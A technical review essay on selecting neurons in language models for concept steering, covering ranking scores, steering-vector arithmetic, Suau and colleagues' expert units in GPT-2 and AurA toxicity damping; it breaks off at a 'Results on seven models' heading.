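# Selecting neurons for concept steering in language models by their activation on concept inputs

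## How neurons are ranked and used for steering

Concept steering makes a language model write more or less about a concept by changing the model's activations while it runs. The concept can be a topic such as birds, a quality such as toxicity, or a whole language. The model's weights don't change, and the prompt need not mention the concept. One family of methods steers through individual neurons. A researcher runs the model on texts with and without the concept, finds the neurons whose activations best distinguish the two groups, and sets those neurons to a chosen level while the model generates new text. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) introduced average precision, one of the usual scores for ranking neurons, to this kind of steering in experiments on GPT-2.

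The researcher picks neurons by how they respond to text the model reads, then uses them to change the text it writes. But a neuron that responds to text about birds may not make the model write about birds, and the researcher can't tell from the ranking alone whether it will.

### A neuron's two sides

A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

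Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The neurons being ranked are the hidden units of the feed-forward part. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers, or about 37,000 in total.

A neuron has input weights and output weights, both of them vectors as long as the residual stream. It takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function that mostly cuts off negative values. The outcome is the neuron's activation, h. The neuron then adds its output weights, multiplied by h, to the stream. So the input weights settle when the neuron fires and how hard, and the output weights settle what it contributes when it does. For a layer with n neurons the feed-forward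 output is a plain sum, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote it:

h_1 · w_out,1 + h_2 · w_out,2 + … + h_n · w_out,n

Some models add a constant bias vector on top.

Newer models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. To compute its activation, a gated neuron takes the dot product of the input with each set, applies the nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that this activation can be strongly negative. This matters for steering because the neuron then subtracts its output weights from the stream.

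A neuron's output weights need not resemble its input weights. In principle, training could produce a neuron that detects birds perfectly but whose output weights promote commas. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the input and output weights agree in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, it took the training text that activated the neuron most and compared the next token in that text with the token that the neuron's output weights promote most. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

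That test is stricter than steering requires. A neuron that fires on text about Ireland and promotes "Dublin" would count as a failure if the next word in the text was "and". Reading a low layer's output weights directly as vocabulary tokens also assumes that all layers use the same encoding, which the paper calls naive. Still, nothing in the result suggests that neurons that detect a concept also promote it by default.

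Gerstner and Schütze directly compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 gated models, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions, −1 for opposite ones). They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it writes roughly the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron if it writes the opposite direction. With a cut-off of 0.5, about a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. Most of these are enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical cosine similarity between input and output weights turns negative towards the last layers.

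A depletion neuron may rank at the top because it detects the concept perfectly, but increasing its activation would remove the concept from the residual stream. It is hard to say how often this happens in steering, because directions in weight space don't correspond exactly to concepts. Gerstner and Schütze found nearly orthogonal vectors that represented the same idea, and they left intervention experiments for later work.

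### How a set of neurons becomes a steering vector

Suppose a researcher picks a set S of neurons in one layer and holds each neuron j in S at a fixed value g_j, whatever the text. The neurons of one layer do not feed each other, so those outside S go on adding what they added before. Each neuron in S now adds g_j · w_out,j where it would have added h_j · w_out,j. Subtract the old sum from the new one, and everything outside S cancels, along with any bias. What remains is the change to the residual stream:

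Δ = Σ (g_j − h_j) · w_out,j, over all j in S

This Δ is a steering vector. *Steer2Edit* (2026) makes the same connection, noting that a single neuron's output lies in the same space as the vectors that other steering methods add to the residual stream. The researcher ranked the neurons only by h_j, their responses to inputs. Yet the direction of Δ comes entirely from the output weights w_out,j, which played no part in the ranking.

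The sum of g_j · w_out,j in Δ is the same at every token. The rest of Δ varies because it subtracts what the neurons in S would have contributed without clamping. If these neurons are inactive on most text, Δ is close to constant. But if a neuron's activation is already above its target, clamping lowers it. With a target of 3.25 and a natural activation of 5, the clamp adds −1.75 times the neuron's output weights. An intervention meant to strengthen a concept then weakens this neuron's contribution where the concept is strongest.

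The same formula covers other interventions. Adding a constant c_j to each activation gives Δ = Σ c_j · w_out,j, which is the same vector at every token. Multiplying each activation by a damping factor a gives Δ = −(1 − a) · Σ h_j · w_out,j, which is zero at tokens where the neurons are inactive.

Geva and colleagues worked out the direct effect of Δ on the next word in 2022. Suppose a vocabulary token's output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with a neuron's output weights. Raising the neuron from 0 to 3.25 adds 3.25 × 0.5, or about 1.6, to that token's logit. Its odds against a token with a dot product of zero then rise by a factor of e^1.6, roughly five. This calculation doesn't use the neuron's input weights. It also leaves out the final normalisation and the indirect effect of later layers processing the altered stream, which can't be calculated from the dot product.

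When S spans several layers, h_j must mean the value the neuron would have had in the steered run, not its value in the original run, because a change in one layer alters the activations in later layers. The formula also assumes that the feed-forward output is added to the residual stream unchanged. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) treats setting a neuron and adding its output vector as the same operation in models that normalise the stream only before a layer reads it. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 also rescale the feed-forward output before adding it, so the two operations are not equivalent in these models, and the rescaling limits how much one neuron can change the residual stream.

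### The recipe

With those qualifications, the method takes four steps.

1. Build a concept set: positive texts that contain the concept and negative texts that do not. Suau and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of each, with more negatives than positives because texts without a given concept vary more.
2. Run the model over all of them and give every neuron a score for how well its activation separates positives from negatives.
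3. Rank the neurons by score and keep the top k.
4. While the model generates, set, raise or damp those k neurons.

The first three steps require only forward passes and sorting, with no training or gradients. Two choices in these steps can change which neurons rank highest.

A neuron has an activation at every token, but the scores used to rank neurons need one value per text, so a method has to choose how to reduce the activations to a single number. For example, if a 40-token text mentions a sparrow once, before the last token, and a neuron has an activation of 8 on "sparrow" and 0 everywhere else, its maximum is 8, its average is 0.2, and its value at the last token is 0.

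Suau and colleagues take the maximum, as does *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which scores a unit by its strongest response anywhere in the input. The maximum suits concepts that show up in a word or two. But longer texts have more chances to produce a high value, so a difference in length between the two groups can affect the ranking. The maximum also misses neurons that respond through negative activations. Gerstner and Schütze describe one in the model OLMo-7B that predicts "when" as its activation goes strongly negative.

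An average over tokens suits properties that run through a whole text, such as tone or language. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds vectors in the residual stream and averages over the tokens of the model's answer before comparing the two groups. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, also works on the residual stream but takes the activations at each text's last token. By then attention can have gathered information from all the earlier tokens, but the result depends on how the text ends. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, ignore activation strength and measure the share of tokens on which a unit is active.

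### Three scores and what they reward

The other choice is the score itself. Three are common.

A neuron's average precision (AP) is calculated by sorting the texts from highest to lowest activation, finding the precision at each positive text, and averaging these precisions. The precision at a text is the share of positives among all texts down to and including it. AP is 1 if every positive text ranks above every negative one. For a neuron that responds at random, AP is roughly the share of positives in the set, so an AP of 0.5 is about chance level in a balanced set but well above chance in a set with one positive in ten.

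AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive text activates the neuron more than a random negative one. Chance level is 0.5 regardless of the proportion of positive to negative texts.

The mean difference is the neuron's average activation on positive texts minus its average on negative ones.

Take two neurons and eight texts.

| | Positive texts | Negative texts | AUROC | AP | Mean difference |
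|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 2.75 |
| Neuron B | 20, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 4.88 |

Neuron A ranks one negative text, with an activation of 2, above a positive text with an activation of 1. The precisions at its four positives are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, which average 0.95. The positive text has the higher activation in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a positive and a negative text, so the AUROC is 0.94. The neuron's average activation is 3.25 on the positive texts and 0.5 on the negative ones.

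Neuron B has an activation of 20 on one positive text and barely responds to the other three, which rank below all the negatives. The precisions at the four positives are 1, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, for an AP of 0.57. Software that treats the three tied texts as a single step gives 0.63. A positive text outranks a negative one in only 4 of the 16 pairs. But the one large activation raises the positive average to 5.08, so B's mean difference is well above A's.

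A researcher who wants one neuron therefore gets neuron A from AP or AUROC and neuron B from the mean difference. AP and AUROC use only the order of the activations, so a neuron that activates weakly but consistently on the concept can rank above one that activates strongly but only occasionally. The mean difference uses the size of the activations, so a single text with a very large activation can determine the result. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that activations tend to grow with depth, so ranking all of a model's neurons by raw mean difference will be biased towards the later layers.

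All three scores measure how a neuron responds to inputs, so they don't show that A is the better neuron to steer with. If A's output weights promoted punctuation and B's promoted the names of birds, every number in the table would stay the same. *Localizing predictive concepts* states that activations characterise what a unit detects, and that capturing how later layers use the unit requires a different kind of score, which traces an output back through the network. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) likewise lists AUROC and the mean difference as ways of checking what a unit responds to.

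Neurons can also rank at the top by luck. If a neuron has nothing to do with the concept, ranking eight texts by its activation, four of them positive, is equally likely to produce any of 70 patterns of positives and negatives. One of the 70 is a perfect ranking, so more than 500 of GPT-2's 37,000 neurons would have an AP of 1 by chance. With a few hundred texts, a perfect score by luck is practically impossible, but the highest scores in a long list still overstate how selective the neurons are. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured the selectivity of single neurons as d′, the difference between a neuron's average activations on positive and negative texts, divided by the spread around those averages. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the texts they had used to pick the neurons and about 2 on new texts. For several concepts,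 the value on new texts was lower than the value they got for meaningless pseudo-concepts.

### What the recipe takes for granted

Even an honest score on fresh texts leads to good steering only under some conditions. There are four, and none of them is safe.

The most important assumption is that a neuron that detects the concept also promotes it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguished between information that a neuron holds and information that the model uses. They studied multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and their neurons were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not feed-forward hidden units. They compared three ways of ranking neurons for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. Two used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the attribute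 from the activations. The third, Probeless, sorted neurons by the absolute value of the mean difference.

They then used the rankings to predict the attribute with a classifier, using only the top neurons, and to intervene on the model by shifting those neurons' values from one label towards another. An intervention succeeded if the model produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". The ranking from a Gaussian probe, which models each neuron's values as a bell curve, was the best for prediction with small sets of neurons but came last in most of the interventions. The neurons that best predicted the attribute were therefore not the ones that most affected the output when shifted. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting the Gaussian ranking's top 140 neurons produced the intended kind of change in 16 percent of predictions, while Probeless reached 40 percent with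 80 neurons.

This comparison is biased towards the mean difference. Antverg and Belinkov shifted each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, so ranking by mean difference selects the neurons that the intervention will move furthest. The result is better evidence for the distinction between information a model holds and information it uses than for any particular score.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, define a concept neuron only by its strong activation on the concept's tokens and rank neurons with Probeless. In DistilGPT2, a small model they had fine-tuned to tag names in text, they removed the half of the neurons ranked highest for place names and, in a separate run, a random half. The random removal did more damage, cutting the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) from 0.443 to 0.219. The score covers all kinds of names, and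 half the neurons is a lot to remove, so this isn't a clean test of the concept. But it shows why interventions on top-ranked neurons need a matched random control. For steering, Wu and colleagues report that clamping the most selective single feed-forward neurons degraded the output without introducing the concept, whereas adding a direction from the whole residual stream introduced it.

The recipe also treats neurons as independent, as Suau and colleagues acknowledge, because it scores each one separately and takes the top k. The formula for Δ implies that clamping two excellent detectors has almost no effect if their output weights are opposite. If twenty detectors have nearly the same output weights, clamping them all produces a push in that direction twenty times as large as the researcher may have intended.

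Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. For the 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues had people inspect the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 neurons. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, though some may well be related. In ordinary use, the other active neurons can make up for this ambiguity, since a concept may correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a single one. Clamping a neuron to a high value without those others also promotes whatever else its output weights favor. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active units out of many, are meant to produce units with a single meaning, although *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that plain neurons are almost as interpretable.

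The ranking can also select neurons that respond to some other difference between the concept texts and the comparison texts. If the bird texts come from an encyclopedia and the others from a chat forum, the top-ranked neurons may be detectors of encyclopedic prose. Jones's direction for philosophy is based on 16 short texts, half philosophical ("Is there something it is like to be me?") and half neutral ("The package weighs two kilograms."). The philosophical examples that Jones quotes are questions and the neutral ones are statements. Because Jones takes the reading at the last token, some of the difference could be between a question mark and a full stop. Jones used a better design for hostility, comparing hostile statements with matched kind ones. Testing on fresh texts from the same two sources does not solve this problem, because they carry the same accidental difference.

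Finally, the researcher chooses the level g_j, usually the neuron's average activation on positive texts, to imitate the presence of the concept. For neuron A this average is 3.25, an ordinary value for that neuron. For neuron B it is 5.08, which is not close to B's activation on any of the eight texts. If the researcher took each text's maximum over tokens, the clamp holds the neuron at its average peak on every token. Real text about birds does not keep one neuron that high throughout, let alone k neurons at once.

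*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) instead sets units to the 99th percentile of their responses to raise a concept and to the 1st percentile to suppress one. The level chosen can matter as much as the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 towards the other gender. This changed 49 percent of the model's predictions, and 37 percent of all predictions were the intended error, the right word in the wrong form. Setting the same neurons to zero produced errors in 1 percent of predictions, none of them the intended kind.

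## Expert units in GPT-2

Steering with a single neuron is older than GPT-2. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read text one byte at a time, carrying forward a state of 4,096 units that it updated at each step. They fitted a simple classifier to the state at the end of each review, with a penalty that favors relying on few units, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together.

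They then held this "sentiment unit" at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. It wrote praise at +1 and complaints at −1, though some of the complaints also contain praise (one begins "Great little item"), possibly because the training set had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The evidence is a table of five random samples for each setting, with no count of how often the method works.

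In this case, the unit that detected the concept also produced it. That is less surprising in Radford and colleagues' network than it would be in a transformer. Their network has only one layer, so a unit affects the output almost directly, and the state holds only what the network has learned to keep for predicting later bytes. GPT-2 large has 36 layers, and a neuron in the fifth may compute something that the sixth uses but that has no simple relation to the next word.

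A sentiment classifier also did nearly as well or slightly better without the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28 to 91.77 percent on IMDB and rose from 91.76 to 91.87 percent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film reviews. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. So a neuron can be an excellent detector of something that the network also stores in many other places. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier, not from the running network, so their result doesn't show how much the network's generated text depends on it.

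They also found a weakness in the classifier, which used only the network's final state. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review therefore cut its accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. A classifier that averaged the state over the whole text still scored 89.13 percent.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

At Apple, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff took up single-unit steering in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020). The paper mostly compares models. They count how many of 1,641 concepts each model has a very good detector for, and find that this count correlates with the model's performance on standard tasks. Steering comes last in this paper but is the main subject of their 2022 paper, which makes nearly the same argument for it.

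Let x be a text, and let y = c mean that the text contains concept c. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) · p(x)

The left side is the distribution a steered model should sample from, which is the probability of a text x given that it contains the concept c. On the right, p(x) is the probability that the model generates x without steering, and p(y = c | x) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that x contains the concept. Suau and colleagues call this a "product of experts", a term they borrow from Geoffrey Hinton. One expert, p(x), favors fluent text, and the other, p(y = c | x), favors text that contains the concept. A text has to score well on both to be likely under the product.

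Suppose a model would write "a sparrow sang" with probability 0.01 and "a lawyer called" with probability 0.04, and a bird classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.05. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.009 and 0.002, so the sparrow sentence goes from a quarter as likely as the lawyer sentence to 4.5 times as likely.

Earlier methods used a classifier outside the model. Suau and colleagues hypothesize that the model already contains one. They treat the units that best classify the concept, measured by average precision, as parts of this internal classifier and call them expert units. Forcing these units to be active should then raise p(y = c | x) and make the concept more present in the text.

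Bayes' rule holds for any classifier and any distribution over texts, so it can't show whether GPT-2 contains a classifier or, if it does, uses it to generate text. The 2020 paper instead argues from neuroscience, citing evidence that brains rely more on selective groups of neurons as they learn. Suau and colleagues no longer hedge in their slides for the 2022 conference, which state that the two factors "already co-exist" in the pre-trained model.

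Single units in GPT-2 classify birds almost perfectly, so the model does contain a bird classifier. But the formula works only if the classifier responds to the text, giving the sparrow 0.9 and the lawyer 0.05. A classifier clamped at "yes" gives both 0.9. The products are then 0.009 and 0.036, so the lawyer remains four times as likely as the sparrow. Taken literally, the formula implies that clamping the model's concept classifier does nothing. If clamping does steer the model, it does so through the units' output weights and the later layers, which the formula leaves out.

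A better argument is that text mentioning birds tends to keep mentioning them, and language models learn this pattern. If a model records earlier mentions of birds in certain neurons, and later layers use those neurons to predict the next word, then switching them on should make the model write as if its input had mentioned birds. Suau and colleagues (2020) come close to this argument when they justify setting the clamp level from input sentences rather than from sentences the model generates. They say the two are closely related because the model generates each piece of text from what came before. This is a sensible guess about how GPT-2 works, but it assumes that neurons that detect a concept also produce text about it, which is the claim in question and can only be settled by experiments.

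### The units they ranked

Suau and colleagues use essentially the four-step recipe described earlier, with AP as the score and the mean response on positive sentences as the clamp level (in 2020 they used the median). The sentences come from OneSec, a dataset in which each sentence has one keyword labeled with its sense in the WordNet dictionary. Positive sentences contain the keyword in the chosen sense, and negative sentences are about other words. Finding the experts for one concept in the smallest GPT-2 takes about 37 seconds with a GPU.

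The ranked "units" are all the outputs of four linear layers in each block, a broader group than feed-forward neurons. GPT-2 large has 1,280 residual stream coordinates and nine times as many units in each of its 36 blocks, for a total of 414,720 units. Four-ninths of these are hidden units of the feed-forward part. A third are the query, key and value coordinates that attention uses to decide which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. The other two-ninths are the coordinates of what the attention and feed-forward parts add to the stream. Clamping a query coordinate changes which earlier tokens attention reads, so there is no fixed vector of output weights to multiply, and the formula for the steering vector Δ doesn't apply.

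Most of the good detectors are feed-forward units. Suau and colleagues found in 2020 that, at a cut-off of 0.95 AP, the feed-forward hidden layers of GPT-2 large detect about 3.5 times as many concepts as the query, key and value layers, and more than ten times as many as the layers that write to the residual stream.

They also found more detectors in shallow layers than in deep ones. This complicates steering, because in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, early neurons almost never promoted the word that came next in the text that activated them most. Ranking by AP may therefore select many units from the layers where detecting a concept is least related to directly promoting it. Early units can still steer the output, but their influence has to pass through many later layers.

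A high AP is easier to get here than it sounds, because the positive sentences for "bird" all contain the word and the negatives never do. A neuron that detected only the token "bird", and nothing about its meaning, would score close to 1. The best unit in GPT-2 large scores 0.9995. The 2020 paper also has a harder test with 297 pairs of word senses, in which the negatives contain the same keyword with another meaning. Some units still do well. For example, the best unit for distinguishing "lead" the metal from "lead" in a race has an AP of 0.9911. But only 10 of the 297 pairs reach 0.985 in GPT-2 large, and many stay below 0.8. Much of what these units detect is probably the word itself, which usually appears with the intended meaning. The 2022 paper uses only the easier kind of concept set, in which the negatives don't contain the keyword.

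### Birds, lead and work

The best-known demonstration is a table that first appeared in 2020. It shows how GPT-2 large continues "Once upon a time" as Suau and colleagues clamp more of the top units for "bird". With none clamped, the story is about a friend who taught high-school English. With 40, it is about treasures and a horse. With 60, there is "an invasion of house sparrows", and with 80, ancestors ride on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, or 0.048 percent of the total, the sentence breaks down into repetitions of "bird".

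Suau and colleagues use their formula to explain the collapse, arguing that at 200 units the concept expert outweighs the expert for fluent text. A more mechanical explanation also fits. The clamp holds each unit at its average peak activation on every token, so the 200 units contribute the same output regardless of context, and much of that output seems to favor "bird".

The table has only one sentence for each setting, so it doesn't show how often steering with 60 units produces a mention of a bird. It also can't show which of those units matter. The results could look the same if five units promoted bird words and the other 55 detected the concept without helping to steer the output.

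The examples for "lead" are more impressive. With 50 units clamped for the sense of being ahead in a race, GPT-2 generates a story in which someone starts "at the front" and a man rises to the podium. With 100 units clamped for the metal, the text mentions a nickel base, zinc and copper. Neither text contains the word "lead". Because the negative examples in the concept sets never contain "lead", the selected units could have been simple keyword detectors, but the output follows the topic rather than the keyword. Again, there is only one sample for each sense.

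Other examples are mixed. Steering with sixty "elevator" units on a prompt about talking unicorns produces text that mentions "unusual levitation and deceleration" but no elevator. A comparison with other methods on "football" appears to favor expert units, but the paper says its samples are cherry-picked.

Suau and colleagues report a failure for "work", in the sense of a thing someone has made. The best unit has an AP of only 0.8508, and they present the failure as what happens when a model lacks good experts. With 40 units clamped, the text is strange and doesn't contain "work". With 100, the model writes "WORK" repeatedly. So the mediocre detectors did promote the word, but the text was not grammatical. The best "bird" unit has a nearly perfect AP, yet clamping the top 200 "bird" units causes a similar collapse. The difference is that "bird" has a few settings between no effect and collapse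 that produce readable text, while "work" apparently has none. One failed concept is too little evidence to attribute that difference to AP.

### Gender parity

In the one large experiment, which is about pronouns, Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates to make 1,037 prompts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior desired that". GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, continues some of these mostly with "she" and others mostly with "he". They clamped the top k units for "woman" or for "man" and generated 100 continuations of each prompt at each value of k. They then measured the probability of "she" or "her" minus the probability of "he" or "his". The parity point is the k at which this difference is zero.

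The median parity point is 15.3 units for "woman" and 3.85 for "man". Only whole units can be clamped, so the fractions presumably come from interpolating between tested values such as 3, 10 and 30, which appear in the slides. In their abstract, Suau and colleagues describe this as steering with as few as three units.

These numbers are small because many prompts start near parity and need only a small change to reach it, so they don't show that four units make GPT-2 write about men. One unit is enough for a tenth of the prompts. Sixteen prompts need more than 20 "man" units, and 15 of those are about nurses. For "woman", 38 prompts need more than 20 units, including some about warriors, priests, saints, cops and footballers. With 100 continuations for each setting, sampling alone can shift the measured gap between the pronouns by about 0.1, so the parity point of any single prompt is rough.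 The medians over so many prompts are more reliable.

They compared their method with two others that use an outside signal. FUDGE uses a separate classifier, trained on 10 million sentences, to reweight the model's next-word probabilities. PPLM-BoW shifts the model's internal state to make a given list of words more likely. The perplexities below are medians at the parity point, computed with the original GPT. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated texts repeat one another, so lower is better. The correlations are between an occupation's initial pronoun gap and the steering strength needed to reach parity.

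| Method | Perplexity, "woman" | Perplexity, "man" | Self-BLEU-3 | Correlation, "woman" | Correlation, "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 | 0.13 | −0.81 | 0.65 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 | 0.30 | −0.76 | −0.10 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 | 0.46 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

Expert units damage the text least, with a perplexity of 80 on their worst prompt, against 150 for FUDGE. But the other methods were at a disadvantage, because Suau and colleagues gave each of them a one-word list, "woman" or "man", and then scored them on "she" and "he". To shift the pronouns, FUDGE had to push the probability of writing the listed word above 0.5, and PPLM-BoW above 0.9, which is bound to produce odd and repetitive text. The expert units came from hundreds of whole sentences about women or men, in which pronouns are presumably common. Suau and colleagues concede that a richer word list might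 help the other methods, and add that it isn't obvious how to write one.

The correlations show that the further a prompt starts from parity, the more units it takes to get there. The signs differ only because "woman" units correct a gap in favor of "he" and "man" units correct a gap in favor of "she". Suau and colleagues hope to use this relationship to choose k in advance. It is weak evidence that expert units are the model's own concept classifier, because any method that pushes the pronouns by a roughly constant amount per step would produce such a correlation. For "woman", FUDGE produces one almost as strong with a classifier that isn't part of GPT-2.

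Producing "he" and "she" equally often is also a narrow kind of parity. Suau and colleagues print five continuations of "The warrior desired that", generated with 30 "woman" units clamped, to show that the grammar survives, and it does. In one, the warrior wants to be with her lover, and in another she hopes to be able to bear children. The units therefore appear to encode much more about women than the word "she", including associations that someone correcting for gender bias would not want to add.

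These results don't test whether the units chosen by AP were the right ones, because the experiment has no matched random control and doesn't compare the top "woman" units with units chosen by another rule.

### The test of the ranking

Suau and colleagues ran one test of the ranking. There are about 10^136 ways to choose 30 units from GPT-2 large, too many to search for the best set, so they moved down the ranking in steps. They clamped units 1 to 30, then only units 31 to 60, and so on, each time measuring the probability of the target pronoun. With the prompt "The nurse said that", they clamped units for "man" and measured the probability of "he". With "The doctor said that", they clamped units for "woman" and measured the probability of "she". For comparison, they also clamped ten random sets of 30 units and ran the model without any clamp.

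The top 30 units gave the highest probability for both prompts, and the effect mostly shrank further down the list. This is some evidence that AP is related to steering, since otherwise there would be no reason to expect the top group to come first for either prompt. The units were also selected on sentences containing "man" but tested on "he", which counts in the method's favor.

Still, Suau and colleagues used only two prompts, though they had 1,037 ready to use. Both involve gender, and in both the result is a single short word that GPT-2 was already fairly likely to write. This is about the easiest way to test whether a neuron that detects men also promotes "he". A subject like birds would be a harder test, because GPT-2 would have to bring it up in a sentence that could be about anything, and they didn't repeat the test for a subject of that kind.

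The random sets are also a weak control. The paper describes them only as random subsets, with no matching by layer or type of unit. More than half of a typical random set would then be attention coordinates and layer outputs, while the top-ranked units are probably mostly feed-forward ones. Clamping may also change the top units' activations more. A unit with a high AP peaks higher on positive sentences than on others, so holding it at its average positive peak takes it beyond its usual range, whereas an unselective unit is held at an ordinary peak. Some of the advantage of the top 30 could therefore come from the size of Δ rather than its direction. Random sets from the same layers, scaled to give a Δ of the same length, would have separated the effect of direction from that of size.

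The decline down the list isn't smooth either. For the nurse prompt, the probability of "he" rises again when units 121 to 150 are clamped, and for the doctor prompt, the probability of "she" rises again at units 91 to 120. These units are worse detectors than those ranked just above them but better at producing the pronoun. Suau and colleagues suggest that some good experts are missing from the top 30, or that units should be chosen jointly instead of one at a time. The simplest explanation is that AP ignores output weights. A few units with strong output weights for "he" could rank anywhere by AP, and clamping whichever group contained them would make "he" more likely.

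They think modelling how units act together, rather than independently, might also make it possible to steer the model toward more abstract concepts, such as poetry or a formal style. They also leave open what happens when the set of units includes some that detect the concept poorly.

They also found that setting the expert units to zero does not remove a concept, although clamping them high can induce it. This fits badly with the idea of a built-in classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest's result for the sentiment unit suggests one reason, which is that many other units may hold the same information, so the model can do without its best detectors.

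## Toxicity neurons: turning a concept down

Suau and colleagues remarked in 2022 that zeroing expert units doesn't remove a concept, but they gave no figures. They also suggested aggressive language as a target for future work, which Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) took up in *Whispering Experts*. They looked for neurons that detect toxic text, turned them down, and measured how toxic the model's own writing was afterward.

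Turning a neuron down is more limited than turning it up, because zeroing it removes only what it was contributing, while clamping it can add as much of its output weights to the residual stream as the researcher wants. Other units may also hold the same information, so failing to suppress a concept is weak evidence that the neurons don't promote it.

### Zeroing, damping and AurA

The units in this study are the outputs of the linear maps in each feed-forward part, taken before the nonlinear function. They include the hidden neurons and the coordinates of the vector that the feed-forward part adds to the stream. Suau and colleagues developed their method on MPT-7B, which has 655,360 such units. As in 2022, they took each unit's maximum over a text, but they ranked the units by AUROC instead of average precision because AUROC's chance level is always 0.5. The two rankings gave similar results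 on MPT-7B.

They first zeroed the top k units. On MPT-7B, this reduced toxicity slightly when k was small, but beyond about 2,000 units, or 0.3 percent of the total, both perplexity and toxicity rose. Zeroing units at the best k reduced toxicity only 1.1-fold, which is consistent with the remark from 2022.

Next they multiplied the top k units by a constant between 0 and 1. They reasoned that a damped unit, unlike one set to zero, would still vary with the context. A factor of 0.5 worked best on MPT-7B. It let them intervene on about 4,000 units and cut toxicity up to 2.3-fold, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.98 to 6.90. However, the method requires finding both k and the factor for each model.

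Their third method, AurA (short for AUROC adaptation), removes both choices. It leaves every unit with an AUROC of 0.5 or less alone and multiplies each of the others by

a = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A perfect detector gets a factor of 0 and a unit at chance level gets 1. For a unit with an AUROC of 0.8, the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so a response of 5 becomes 2. Because the scaling comes before the nonlinear function, the neuron's activation doesn't shrink by the same factor. With GELU, which GPT-2 uses, scaling an input of 2 down to 0.8 reduces the activation from 1.95 to 0.63, about a third of its original value.

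AurA dampens a huge number of units, since roughly half of those unrelated to toxicity will have an AUROC above 0.5 by chance. This is mostly harmless because the formula barely changes them. With the 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic texts in this study, chance moves an AUROC by about 0.014, which corresponds to a damping factor of 0.97. By contrast, zeroing the same units or damping them all by a constant raises MPT-7B's perplexity above 1,000. The lowest factors in each model are around 0.2 to 0.3, so the best toxicity detectors have an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9. They are good detectors, but weaker than the "bird" units in GPT-2.

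The factors never change, so a developer can multiply them into the model's weights and biases once, and the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original. *SGM* (2025) applies the same formula to models that handle images as well as text, but only to neurons whose AUROC is above a chosen threshold.

### Results on seven models

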